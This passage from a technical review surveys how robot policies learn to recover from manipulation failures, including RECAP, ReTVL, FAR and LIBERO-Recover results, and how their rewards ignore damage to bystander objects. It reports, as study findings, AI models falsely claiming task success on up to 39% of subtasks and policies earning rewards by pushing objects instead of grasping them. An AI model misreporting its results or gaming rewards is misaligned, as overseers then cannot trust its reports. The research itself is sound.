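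Robot recoveries therefore remain necessary, but fewer are needed when human recoveries are added. Training on 80 robot recoveries per task gave a 60% success rate, while 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, which took about the same effort to collect, gave 85%. Ge and colleagues tested only the kinds of failure seen in training, mostly with the object still in the gripper. These figures may not apply to a jar that has rolled away, since Liu and colleagues found in *LIBERO-Recover* that recovery training transferred only weakly.

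### Retries already in the recordings

A policy that imitates the mistakes in old demonstrations learns to make them, but deleting the mistakes, as BEHAVIOR's organisers did, also removes the recoveries. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the mistakes less weight in training. Its method, ReTVL, needs a person to mark the moment in each retry when the demonstrator begins to correct the mistake.

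A value model then learns to score how well the task is going. It learns from ordinary frames to raise the score over a successful demonstration. Around each marked moment, it learns from pairs of frames to lower the score as the mistake develops and raise it again during the correction. Backing away from a bad grasp therefore counts as progress, even though the gripper is moving away from the object.

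The weight of an action chunk depends on r, the change in score while it runs. If μ is the average change over the dataset and σ its standard deviation, the weight is approximately

(r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. A chunk with average progress gets a weight of 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations worse gets no weight at all.

Qin and colleagues tested this on four real tasks with 20 trials each. Average success was 41% for plain imitation, 63% with weights from a value model that assumed steady progress, and 80% with ReTVL. Plain imitation gives every chunk a weight of 1. For chunks that humans had labelled as bad, the steady-progress model lowered the average weight to 0.54, and ReTVL lowered it to 0.11. ReTVL's value model needed only 30 annotated recordings per task, so a developer with a large archive could probably annotate enough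 of it. The method assumes that corrections work, and the team notes that failed corrections and exploratory retries may not fit this assumption.

### Who decides that a recovery is good enough?

| Method | Who or what decides | What a recovery must do | Where safety enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaC (Hu and colleagues) | The operator | Return to a familiar state, then complete the step | The operator's own care |
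| FLARE (Zhao and colleagues) | A formula for retries, an operator for resets | Reach the start of the next step, or restore the object | The operator's own care, for resets only |
| FailSafe (Lin and colleagues) | A simulator | Make the failed task succeed on replay | A rule that limits collisions between the gripper and its target |
| EgoRecovery (Ge and colleagues) | An annotator | Start from a valid failure and complete the correction, with clean recordings | The demonstrator's own care |
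| ReTVL (Qin and colleagues) | An annotator and a value model | Raise the predicted progress | The demonstrator's own care |

People steering a robot usually avoid hitting fragile objects such as a glass bowl, and a policy that imitates them picks up some of this caution without anyone writing a rule for it. But operators can only avoid objects that are present, so if nobody put a bowl on the laboratory table, the recordings contain no examples of avoiding one.

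FLARE's bridging motions interpolate directly between two poses, without a planner to check for obstacles. Zhao and colleagues accept some invalid trajectories in exchange for more data. The direct route is harmless in an uncluttered simulation, but in the kitchen, a robot whose policy has learned to take it may hit the bowl.

The supplement to *FLARE* says that all recovery and reset actions must strictly obey predefined safety constraints and that operators must keep an emergency override, but it doesn't specify any constraints. Its prompt for sorting failures asks for the cause, the time, the objects involved and the best strategy, but doesn't ask about danger. The prompt also instructs the model to choose the object the robot must handle first, which may not be the one in the subgoal. For example, if a coffee capsule is stuck under a lid, the recovery begins with the machine.

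FailSafe's replay is the most rigorous test of the five, but it would accept a correction that knocked over a neighbouring object, as long as the cube ended up in the right place. ReTVL's score drops where a demonstrator stopped to correct something, so if a demonstrator bumped the bowl and carried on, the score would not drop and the bump could receive full weight.

Better tests seem feasible. When Ge and colleagues evaluated their robot, they failed any rollout that knocked over the tube, displaced the fixture or moved the bottom cube, and an annotator could apply the same rules to training data. In FailSafe, the simulator already tracks the position of every object during the replay, so with little extra work the program could reject any correction that moved an object not involved in the task or exceeded a force limit. These checks would cover only objects included in the simulated scene.

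## What recoveries do robots learn from their own attempts?

Imitation teaches a policy only recoveries that resemble something in its recordings, but reinforcement learning can teach it others. The robot attempts the task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The score usually depends on whether the robot finished the task, and sometimes on how long it took. If the robot happens to drag a fallen jar to the wall, tip it upright and get it onto the shelf, training makes it more likely to drag the jar again, even if no human demonstrated that.

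### Pushing before grasping

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues at Google (2018) used more than 580,000 grasp attempts by real robots to train a Q-function, a network that estimates how well things will turn out if the robot makes a given motion in the current scene. The robot makes a motion with a high estimate, then looks again through a single camera before choosing its next motion. It succeeded in 96% of its grasps on unfamiliar objects.

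The team also saw the robot regrasp objects, probe them to find a better grip, and move them into position before trying to pick them up, which ordinary grasping systems did not do. The robot learned these behaviours because it was trained on whether the whole attempt ended in a successful grasp. Pushing a block away from its neighbours makes the next grasp more likely to work, so training also reinforces the push. Zhou and Held's gripper learned to use the wall of a bin in much the same way.

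Shuffling objects around is acceptable in a test bin, but the same training would also reward a robot for pushing a ceramic bowl out of the way on a kitchen counter.

### How RECAP learns from experience

The company Physical Intelligence has applied reinforcement learning to a large VLA. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, RECAP, which is a form of offline reinforcement learning. The team collects a batch of rollouts and then trains the policy on the recordings, instead of updating it while the robot moves.

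The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. For each target task, the team then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of that task and has the robot attempt it. The robot makes some attempts autonomously, while in others an expert watches and takes over to correct mistakes, as in HG-DAgger. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the team retrains the model on all the data collected for the task so far. The team can then repeat the cycle of attempts, labeling and retraining.

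Every step before the last receives a reward of -1. The last step receives 0 if the rollout succeeded and a large negative reward if it failed. A successful rollout's total reward is therefore roughly minus the number of steps, and a failed one's is much lower.

A second network, the value function V, looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts the total reward still to come. If success is certain, this is minus the number of steps left. The network learns from the totals that past rollouts actually achieved. (The team rescales these values to lie between −1 and 0, but whole steps are easier to follow.)

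RECAP then calculates the advantage of each action chunk, which measures how much better things went than the value function predicted:

advantage = reward over the next N steps + V(scene after them) − V(scene before them)

If the advantage is above a threshold set for the task, the chunk gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The expert's corrections get the positive label whatever the value function predicts, though Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't guarantee the best behaviour. The policy trains on all the chunks, with these labels as an extra input. On the deployed robot the label is always "positive", so the policy produces the kind of motion that went with better-than-predicted progress.

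### How a clumsy recovery gets a good label

Suppose the jar is on its side. In past rollouts that reached a scene like this, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, after 200 more steps on average. The other 20% failed, with an average remaining reward of −1,200. The value function should then predict

0.8 × (−200) + 0.2 × (−1,200) = −400

In a new rollout, the robot shoves the jar across the counter, pushing the bowl ahead of it, until the jar tips upright against the wall. This takes 100 steps. For a scene with an upright jar, V is −150, so the advantage is

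−100 + (−150) − (−400) = +150

With a threshold of zero, the shove gets a positive label.

In another rollout, the robot lifts its arm over the bowl and lowers it on the far side to get a clean grip. After 100 steps the fingers are in a good position, but the jar is still lying down, and V is −350. The advantage is −100 − 350 + 400 = −50, so the careful approach gets a negative label. The lift that follows may well get a positive one, but the policy has learned to associate going around the bowl with poor progress.

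These numbers are invented, but they show that the shove only has to do better than the average of past attempts, which may be poor after a fall. They also show that moving the bowl carries no penalty unless it makes the rest of the task slower or less likely to succeed. If the robot shoves more often after retraining, the value function will start to predict quicker finishes and the shove's advantage will shrink towards zero, but by then shoving will be the robot's normal response.

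The value function detects mistakes that set the task back. The team shows a successful laundry rollout in which the left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt before the robot recovers and folds it again. In a failed rollout, the robot tips over a water filter it was supposed to take out of a fridge. According to the team, the mistakes in both rollouts get negative advantages. But the shirt and the filter were the objects of the task, so these examples don't show whether knocking over a nearby bowl would also get a negative advantage.

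### What RECAP achieved

The team tested RECAP on a fixed two-armed robot that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso, tasks that take 5 to 15 minutes each. Final success rates were above 90% on everything except the most varied laundry. After the model learned from its own rollouts, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour on varied laundry and espresso as it had before, and failed about half as often. It ran without interruption for 13 hours making espresso, and for over two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home.

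One experiment started with a T-shirt laid on the table in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it wrongly. A fold counted as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 autonomous rollouts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The success labels and some variation in the robot's behaviour were enough to remove the mistake, without expert corrections during those rounds.

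Amin and colleagues call RECAP's exploration relatively naive, because new solutions come only from randomness in the policy and from human interventions. RECAP therefore mostly changes how often the robot does things it already does occasionally. This still matters for safety, because a model trained on thousands of hours of varied data can produce many motions, and a shove that appears in one rollout in a hundred could become routine after a few rounds of training. Someone who tested the first version would have had little warning of the change.

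### Adding recoveries to the robot's failures

A weak policy may never produce a good recovery by chance, and then it can't learn one from its own attempts. Several methods therefore start from the robot's failures but take the corrections from another source.

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, use corrections from human operators on real robots and from a planning program in simulation. The policy first trains on a mixture of expert demonstrations and these corrections. The team cuts away the mistakes that came before each correction, so that the policy doesn't learn to treat a mistake as the cue for a correction. In the second stage, called value-conditioned refinement, the policy sees whole recordings again, but each frame now has a number v attached:

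- In successful rollouts and effective corrections, v is 1.
- In the part of a recording that led up to a corrected failure, v is 0.
- In rollouts that simply failed, v is V × (1 − t/T)³, where V estimates how close the rollout came to success and t/T is the fraction of it that has passed.

Halfway through a failed rollout, v has dropped to an eighth of V, so the policy can still learn something from a good approach that ended in a bad grasp. The deployed robot always uses v = 1, for the same reason that RECAP always uses the positive label.

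According to the paper's abstract, average success when something goes wrong rose from 20% to 75%. This average covers two real tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, with ten trials each, so the robot went from 4 successes in 20 trials to 15. A person disturbed each trial once, for example by moving an object or making it slip. Reaching 75% required four times the original amount of recovery data. With the original 50 recovery recordings per task, the average over four tasks rose only from 20% to 30%, and the first training stage alone reached 37.5%. The labels seem to help once there is enough data. On towel folding, the policy with four times the data succeeded in 7 of 10 disturbed trials with the labels and 2 of 10 without them.

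The same team built FRBench, a benchmark that measures recovery separately from ordinary skill. Each test starts normally, then a program or a person causes a failure, and only what the policy does after that counts as recovery. The simulated part contains 23,453 episodes from 46 tasks, including 6,392 recoveries. In one test, the program held the gripper open for about a second just as it was due to close. Across ten simulated tasks, RePO-VLA raised success after this fault from about 15% to 37% in clean scenes and 43% in randomised ones.

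Liufu and colleagues also compared their method, RePO-VLA, with the offline part of RECAP on the two real tasks. They used a third-party reimplementation of RECAP and gave both methods the same amount of recovery data. RePO-VLA scored 65% to RECAP's 60% with disturbances, and 70% to RECAP's 75% without. Each gap is one trial in 20, too small to show which method is better, and the team declares no winner.

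*ReCoVLA* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the VLA's weights fixed and trains a small extra policy in simulation for each kind of failure. Each policy adds a correction to the VLA's commands. A vision-language model analyzes failed rollouts, identifies the failure and the objects involved, and selects reward terms from a short library. The library includes terms for bringing two things closer together, grasping an object, placing it, and closing a lid. A fixed program combines the selected terms, and the model can't write its own reward.

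The program also adds conditions called stage gates. For example, the robot earns nothing for moving an object towards its destination until it has grasped the object. Without this gate, it could earn the placing reward by pushing a can along the table. In simulation, the VLA alone had a success rate of 36.7% over three tasks. The selected reward terms raised this to 48.3%, and adding the gates raised it to 66.7%. On a real robot, the full system succeeded in 37 of 60 trials (61.7%), compared with 16 for the VLA alone.

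As in *Recova*, a person could review the list of failures before deployment. But the vision-language model has to recognise the failure on the real robot, which it did correctly in about 85% of 117 cases. It also works from five images spaced 15 seconds apart, so the situation can change considerably before it responds.

*Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DGAC, a method that uses prediction to find corrections. Its models are trained on videos of people and then adapted to the robot's own rollouts. When the robot has failed but could still recover, the system generates several candidate motions. A dynamics model predicts what the scene would look like after each one, and a value model estimates how close that scene is to success. The highest-scoring motion becomes training data.

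The method raised average success from 40% to 81% over seven real tasks. In a comparison on five tasks, it succeeded 85.3% of the time, while RECAP without any human corrections succeeded 61.3% of the time. RECAP's developers designed it to use such corrections, so leaving them out puts it at a disadvantage, but the comparison is a fair test of what a robot can learn when nobody steps in. Without human intervention, a recovery can also enter the training data because two networks predicted that it would work.

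The teacher can be another AI. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, 2026), a general-purpose AI model takes over a simulated robot shortly before or after a mistake. The model looks at the images, writes short programs to move the arm, and checks the result. The robot's own policy then tries to continue from there. If it can't, the simulation returns to the point where the teacher stopped, and the teacher demonstrates a bit more. A grader scores each of the teacher's actions, and only unbroken runs of good actions go into the training set.

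This process produced 27 accepted corrections from 67 failed rollouts. After training on them, the policy succeeded in 88 of 100 test scenes, compared with 78 after the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. The policy trained on corrections succeeded in 18 scenes where the comparison policy failed, and the reverse happened in 8. The difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.0755). An earlier version of the method, on a different task and policy, raised successes from 102 to 112 out of 130. Both studies were in simulation. Each tested only one round of improvement, so the repeated improvement implied by "recursive" in the title is proposed but untested.

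### Do any of these scores count force, disturbance or damage?

RECAP's reward has no term for force or for disturbing other objects, so damage can affect it only through the success label. When annotators evaluated box assembly, they considered damage to the box as well as how stably the robot had stacked it. If they judged the training rollouts in the same way, a robot that crushed a box to get it into shape would receive the penalty for failure. A developer could also protect the bowl without changing the algorithm, by telling annotators to label any rollout in which it moves a failure. However, one label would have to cover a rollout of 15,000 or more motion commands, and the value function could only learn about damage that the cameras can see.

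RePO-VLA's labels measure progress. Every frame of an effective correction gets a 1, regardless of how hard the gripper pressed or what it knocked along the way. DGAC's value model likewise scores closeness to success. DGAC's dynamics model predicts how points in the scene will move, so it might well predict that the bowl will slide, but the ranking doesn't penalize a motion for that.

The reward in ReCoVLA includes a penalty that grows with the size of a correction and with sudden changes from one correction to the next. This discourages violent swings and keeps the robot close to what the VLA would have done. But it is a poor substitute for a limit on contact force, because a slow, steady push against a bowl incurs almost no penalty. Hu, Huang and colleagues treated collisions more seriously in testing than in training, ending any real-robot trial in which the robot hit its surroundings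 or the wrong object.

In the same paper, a simulated robot trained with such a reward had to bring in wood, but reached a door with a stick in each hand. It learned to drop one stick, open the door and carry on. That is sensible with firewood, but dropping a glass jar could break it, and none of the four kinds of reward term measures whether an object can survive a fall.

Zhang's grader comes closest to a real safety check. It scores each action on a five-point scale from 0 for "harmful" to 1 for "effective", and can use the simulator's records of contacts between objects. Excluding actions that scored below 0.75 from the training set removed nearly half of the teacher's accepted actions. But the grader assesses whether an action helps the task and whether it has an avoidable defect. Knocking the bowl might or might not count as a defect, since the scale doesn't mention bystander objects.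 Adding them to the grader's instructions would be easy, at least in simulation.

Developers can penalize unsafe contact in reinforcement learning, and some train on safety labels. In the methods described here, though, robots learn safe behavior mostly when it also helps them complete the task.

### Retries that change the policy

In all the methods above, training finishes before the robot starts work, so a developer can freeze the policy, knock over a jar a hundred times and see how the robot responds. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the policy between attempts.

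In FAR (failure-aware retry), the arm returns to its starting position after a failed attempt, while the objects stay where they are. The system then uses a value function to find the action chunks after which the chance of success dropped most, by default the worst 10%. For each of these, the policy generates 64 alternatives. The system discards any too similar to the original or too different from it, then keeps the eight that a Q-function scores highest. Ten training updates, which take a few seconds in total, make the policy favour these alternatives over what it did before. During the retry, the system adds random noise to some of the robot's movements, in case the policy has no good alternatives.

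In one simulated example, the gripper pushed a can away while trying to grasp it. FAR picked out the moment of contact as the likely cause, and the robot grasped the can on its second attempt.

The abstract reports average gains of 17.6 percentage points in simulation and 11.7 in the real world. In simulation, average success rose from 47.0% to 63.4% on one set of tasks and from 52.2% to 70.9% on another, relative improvements of about 35%. But the original policy had only one attempt, while FAR allowed up to five. Letting the unchanged policy try again accounts for about 12 of the 17.6 points, which leaves about 5 for the updates and the noise. The real-world tasks were closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot, and pouring from a teapot, with 20 episodes per task and up to three attempts in each. A gain of 11.7 points would be seven more successes in 60 episodes, which is weak evidence of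 an improvement.

The paper reports no measure of harm, such as collisions, spills, or objects pushed out of place. On the real robot, the value function learned from a reward of −0.1 per step and 3 for success, so it doesn't account for force or disturbed objects either. The paper labels the filtered set of alternatives "safe" in its notation, but the filter measures only how far a motion is from the failed one, so a motion at a moderate distance from a missed grasp could still hit the bowl.

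Hao and colleagues took some care on the real robot. They smoothed the noise over time, because rapid jitter can damage the arm, and applied it only to the gripper's position, not its angle. They also write that safe exploration during recovery needs further work. This seems right, particularly when a robot that has just failed to pour from a teapot tries again with random changes to its movements.

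FAR also undermines the usual safety tests. It updates the policy's weights in the seconds between a failed attempt and the next one, and the new weights depend on how the first attempt failed. A hundred test rollouts of the original policy would therefore reveal little about the updated one. A developer could instead test the whole procedure by letting the robot fail, update and retry many times. That would give a useful average rate of harm across many slightly different policies, but the particular policy used in a given retry would still be untested.

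In further simulated experiments, the team made the changes permanent by adding successful retries to the training data and updating the policy, which improved steadily. If random noise had sent the gripper into the jar at a lucky angle and stood the jar upright against the wall, the whole rollout, including what happened to the bowl, would have been added to the training set as a success.

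## How well do current policies recover?

In LIBERO-Recover, a simulated test that Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, policies recovered from about a third of misses that moved nothing, but from only about 3% of failures that left another object in the way. The test contains 2,178 failure states from 130 tasks. These failures arose while policies were attempting ordinary tasks, whereas the failures in RePO-VLA's benchmark are induced deliberately.

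### Four levels of failure

To collect the failures, the team ran several policies on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, without disturbing them. A vision-language model analysed the videos to find when each run went wrong, and sorted the failures into four levels by the minimum the robot would have to do to recover. Four people experienced in steering robots then reviewed the labels and checked that each proposed recovery was physically possible.

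The team had saved the simulator's state throughout, so it could start any policy from the same failure. In each trial, it restored one state, shifted the loose objects by up to 2 cm, and gave the policy 520 steps (26 seconds) to finish the original task. It ran ten trials from each state, five starting with the gripper open and five with it closed. Some policies struggle with a closed gripper; Larchenko and colleagues found that theirs rarely learned to reopen one.

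The table gives the results for six models on four groups of tasks. The averages are simple means of those 24 figures.

| Level | What the robot must do | Kitchen example | Lowest to highest success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action retry | Repeat the action | The gripper misses the jar, which hasn't moved | 7.4–56.9% | 33% |
| 2. Action adaptation | Change the grip, direction or timing | The jar has slid or turned, but the robot can still pick it up directly | 3.6–41.9% | 22% |
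| 3. Object state recovery | Restore the object first | The robot has to stand the jar up before it can continue | 4.2–35.2% | 14% |
| 4. Environmental recovery | Clear something else away first | The bowl now blocks the way to the jar | 0–12.4% | 3% |

Half of the level 4 figures are zero, including all six models' figures on LIBERO-100, the largest group of tasks. A jar on its side could be level 2 or level 3, depending on whether the robot can use it in that position. Liu and colleagues put their fallen juice container in level 2.

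The overall trend is clear, but the individual figures are less reliable. The video-based Wan2-Policy, for example, scored 9.3% at level 1 and 33.1% at level 2 on the same group of tasks. Seven of the 16 figures for π0 match those for OpenVLA-OFT to the decimal, including all four on LIBERO-100, which looks like a copying error. The team also rebuilt the models in a common framework and trained them all on the same LIBERO demonstrations. The table's "π0" uses a different vision-language model from the released π0, so its scores don't measure the released model's performance.

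### Looking more often, and looking back

Recovery success fell in all four groups of tasks as the number of commands the robot executed before looking again rose from 4 (0.2 seconds) to 32 (1.6 seconds). But the Toronto student and Larchenko and colleagues got better results on ordinary tasks when their robots executed more of each chunk of commands. A developer who chooses how many commands to execute based on success at ordinary tasks may therefore make recovery worse without noticing.

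Liu and colleagues also report that policies recover more often when shown the initial scene, presumably because they can compare the current scene with how it looked before the failure. Recovery success rose from 20.8% to 26.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 17.8% to 18.9% for GR00T N1.5, another VLA.

This result is hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the extra input was the eight preceding frames, not the initial scene, and these versions used the same training recipe as the ones trained on recovery data. If that recipe included the recovery data, the proper comparison is with those versions, which scored 25.4% and 21.2%. The extra images would then have raised OpenVLA-OFT's score by 1.4 points and lowered GR00T's by 2.3.

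### Why another benchmark gives higher rates

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies on 200 failure states in the same LIBERO tasks and found recovery rates between 37.8% and 64.4%. Here too, success from normal starts was a poor guide to recovery. π0.5 had the highest recovery rate and succeeded in 94.2% of runs from normal starts, while UnifoLM succeeded more often from normal starts (98.8%) but recovered only 48.0% of the time.

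The higher rates come partly from how the team chose its failures. Four reference policies, including π0.5, made 20 attempts in total at each candidate, and the team kept only those with 2 to 18 successes. This removed the states from which hardly any policy recovers, which probably include many of the kind that LIBERO-Recover places in level 4. The team also created most of the test states by adding random noise to a policy's movements. Li and colleagues also used publicly released models, which may be stronger than the rebuilt ones. A human operator took over in 50 of the scenarios and succeeded in 82% of them, so even a very good policy might not get close to 100%.

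A third benchmark supports the split between easy and hard failures. *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery with two simulated arms. A plain π0 recovered from 38.8% of local failures, such as a missed grasp or a badly placed object, but from only 15.8% of failures where an object had tipped over, dropped or occupied the target. The paper's method raised these rates to 57.2% and 21.2%, a smaller gain for the harder failures.

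### Does recovery training help with ordinary tasks?

Policies also make mistakes in ordinary runs, so a policy that learns to recover should finish more of those runs. To test this, Liu and colleagues had people steer the simulated robot out of 413 failure states, which they kept out of the benchmark. They added the resulting 3,184 successful recoveries to the standard demonstrations and trained two policies on the mixture.

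OpenVLA-OFT's recovery success rose from 20.8% to 25.4%, but its ordinary success fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. GR00T's recovery success rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, and its ordinary success rose from 86.5% to 87.2%. The 20.8% figure is probably an error, since OpenVLA-OFT's scores on the four groups of tasks average 23.0%. Its actual gain in recovery would then be 2.4 points, about half the reported gain.

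Liu and colleagues conclude that recovery training doesn't transfer effectively to failures in ordinary runs. But gains this small would hardly show up in ordinary success even if they transferred perfectly. Suppose that a fraction f of ordinary runs reach a failure state, and that the policy recovers from a fraction r of those. Then

ordinary success = 1 − f(1 − r)

For GR00T, a success rate of 86.5% and an r of 17.8% give an f of about 16.4%. Raising r to 21.2% should therefore raise success in ordinary runs to 87.1%, and the measured rate was 87.2%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the expected gain is only 0.1 to 0.2 points because so few of its runs fail. The data are thus compatible with full transfer, assuming that failures in ordinary runs are about as hard to recover from as those in the benchmark, which may not be true.

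OpenVLA-OFT's small drop in success needs a different explanation. Most of it comes from LIBERO-100, where success fell from 94.5% to 91.6%. Recoveries made up 40% of the frames in the training mixture, and the team froze the policy's vision component, which they had not done in the original training. Either choice could have weakened the policy's ordinary skills.

More worryingly, training on over 3,000 human recoveries improved these policies' ability to recover very little. RaC gained much more from its interventions, but it used them differently. Its operators corrected the current policy's own errors, on one task at a time, over several rounds, and often before anything had fallen. Liu and colleagues spread their recoveries over 110 kinds of task, about 29 for each, and the failures came from several models. RaC's tasks also left much more room for improvement than a benchmark on which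 the policy already scores 97.1%.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that it matters which policy's errors the data contain. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, they put four policies back into failures that each had produced. The policies recovered 15% to 20% of the time, while the best of the other policies recovered from the same states 58% to 70% of the time. Some of this gap results from taking the states from runs that the original policy had failed. Still, it suggests that policies have different weaknesses, and that recovery data from one policy's failures may not cover another's.

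Xiao and colleagues also built their training data around the policy's own errors. They measured how far off its grasps and placements were in 100 preliminary runs, generated similar failures, and collected corrections for them. A monitor then signaled when the policy should correct itself. Success rates in ordinary runs averaged 14.5 percentage points higher in simulation and 15.9 higher on real robots than those of policies given the same number of extra ordinary demonstrations. On seven of the simulated tasks, π0's success rate rose from 39.6% to 60.7%. This is good evidence that recovery training can improve ordinary performance, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the monitor.

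Failures without corrections are much less useful. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) added failed runs to the training data of two VLAs and labelled every run as a success or a failure. With the same amount of training, π0.5 went from solving 7 of 31 test scenes within three attempts to solving 2, and the other policy went from 6 to 1. RECAP also learns from failed runs, but it labels each action chunk separately, so it can still learn from the good parts of a failed run.

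### What policies do when they cannot recover

Liu and colleagues also describe a robot that was supposed to open a drawer but made a placing motion near a plate and never made effective contact with the drawer. Like the robot that carried its empty gripper to the plate, it made later movements that depended on a result it had never achieved.

The policy that reached for fallen containers as if they were upright drifted further from them with each attempt. Its training data included the human recoveries, and so at least some examples of fallen objects.

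The same training didn't teach policies to clear an obstacle first. In one scene, a bowl stands between the gripper and a wine bottle. The robot reaches straight for the bottle, hits the bowl, and pushes the objects into a worse arrangement. In a similar scene, the robot has picked up a bowl instead of the cream cheese beside it. With its gripper open again, it reaches for the cheese and keeps knocking into the bowl. In the kitchen example, the robot would push repeatedly against the ceramic bowl while trying to reach the jar.

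Repeated attempts can therefore make a recoverable situation unrecoverable. The team saved the scene once a second from a failed run in which GR00T was supposed to stack one black bowl on another, then restarted the policy from each saved scene. It succeeded from the first two, which came before the failure, and from none of the later ones. Averaged over the six models, success fell from 38.3% before the failure to 5.0% after it on one group of tasks, and from 26.2% to 0.3% on LIBERO-100. Even the pre-failure rates are far below normal, presumably because these runs were already going wrong.

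Real robots get stuck in the same way. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on a cheap tabletop arm with noisy motors and some play in its joints. The policies moved a pen, sorted coloured blocks, packed snacks into a box and put a pen in a holder, with 20 attempts per policy and task. The researchers recorded a repetition loop whenever the robot repeated movements or swung back and forth without getting closer to the goal. They found loops in 171 of the 181 failed attempts:

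| Policy | Successful attempts | Failed attempts with a loop | Recoveries / opportunities | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 32 of 35 | 8 / 26 | 30.77% |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 39 of 39 | 8 / 39 | 20.51% |
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 49 of 53 | 2 / 31 | 6.45% |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 51 of 54 | 1 / 31 | 3.23% |

The numbers are small enough that the difference between π0.5 and Wall-X could easily be chance, but both clearly recovered more often than the other two policies. Of the 19 recoveries, 11 happened during snack packing, where a dropped packet is usually easy to pick up again.

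*VLCP*, a 2026 paper on robots that rewrite their own control programs, reports that a learned policy called VLA-0 falls into similar loops, typically stalling after a failure or repeating the same error, such as closing the gripper just behind the object. Each repeat wastes time and gives the robot another chance to hit something.

### Two meanings of "recovery rate"

The two studies count different things, so π0.5's 30.77% on the real arm doesn't mean that it recovers better than the policy that scored 20.8% in LIBERO-Recover.

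Liu and colleagues start every policy from the same set of failures, most of which other models produced, and count a success only if the robot completes the whole task in time. Yu and Qiu count the failures each policy runs into as it works, and they count a recovery once the robot restores a valid state and makes progress again. Suppose a robot stands the fallen jar up, grips it, and then drops it at the shelf. Yu and Qiu would count one recovery, but the trial would be a failure in LIBERO-Recover.

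Each policy on the real arm also faces a different mix of failures. A careful policy may avoid easy misses and fail only in hard situations, which would lower its recovery rate even though it is the better policy. The rate also depends on which failures count as opportunities to recover. Yu and Qiu define opportunities as all failure events in the evaluation, but they list only 26 for π0.5, which failed 35 times. They must have excluded some failures, and they give no rule for which ones.

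A simpler measure is the share of a policy's successes that follow a failed first attempt. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026) reports this for a grasping policy trained with reinforcement learning. The policy picked up test objects in 88.1% of episodes, and 19.4% of those successes came after a failed first grasp, without anyone resetting the scene. For the older methods in the comparison, the share was at most 0.8%. However, this policy only has to grasp an object, and a failed grasp often leaves it with much the same problem as before.

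### General AI models in control of a robot

General-purpose AI models recover better than any of these policies in some tests, though they are too slow for fast movements. In *LEAF*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received camera images and sent a simulated arm one movement command at a time. Each of the 40 tasks contains a hidden trap, such as a lock that only turns anticlockwise, so repeating the obvious action never works.

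GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50.0% of first attempts and Opus 5.5 on 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra had noticed and repaired a mistake in 87% of its successes, and Opus 5.5 in 68%. Four smaller robot policies trained on successful runs of the same tasks succeeded at most 16.1% of the time, on a somewhat different selection of scenes. Within three attempts, GPT-6 Astra reached 86.7% and Opus 5.5 reached 82.5%, but in most tasks the simulator put everything back in place between attempts, which a person would have to do in a real kitchen.

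These models also repeat failed strategies. In one task, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid the heavier end of a card off a shelf, and the card fell. In 10 of 11 retries, they slid out the same end again, usually at a different speed or from a slightly different position. Opus 5.5 could carry out recoveries on a set of hard tasks but often hadn't worked out what had gone wrong. When Xie and colleagues told it the hidden cause of its failures, its success on the next attempt rose from 43% to 93%.

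*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu et al., 2026) found the same weakness in longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of subtasks on the first try and 50% after five or more tries. After choosing a wrong approach, the older GPT-5.6 Sol chose a wrong one again in 76% of retries and recovered only 2% of the time.

The models also often report success when they have failed. They did so on 24% to 39% of the subtasks they attempted in *RoboARCade*. In one *LEAF* task, Opus 5.5 had to put cubes into a box with a transparent lid. The arm stopped too early on the way down, and the model inferred that the cube had reached the bottom. It then reported that all the cubes were in place, although two lay on the lid. A completion check like Pixel's, which also relies on a model to interpret camera images, could make the same mistake and let the robot move on to the next subgoal.

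## When does a recovery create a new hazard?

Many failed recoveries only waste time, as when a gripper repeatedly closes on air. Other recoveries endanger something that was safe before the original failure. This can happen even when the robot completes its task, such as putting a jar on a shelf.

A recovery adds a hazard when it introduces an object, region, force, order of events or timing that the approved subgoal gave no reason to consider, and that can cause harm.

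### Applying the test

A hazard is new if a sensible person who read the subgoal and looked at the counter would have little reason to think about it. Anyone who approves "put the glass jar on the shelf" has reason to think about the robot dropping the jar on the way up, so that risk isn't new. The same person has little reason to think about the bowl (an object), the strip of counter along the front edge (a region), or a push strong enough to tip a jar upright against a wall (a force). They also wouldn't expect the robot to let go of the jar before anything supports it (an order of events) or to start moving again after it appears to have stopped (a moment).

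A recovery creates a new hazard only if it meets both parts of the test. Nudging a dry sponge aside brings in a new object, but it is hard to see what harm could follow. Repeating the first grasp may well drop the jar, but the approver could foresee that, so a recovery can be dangerous without creating a new hazard.

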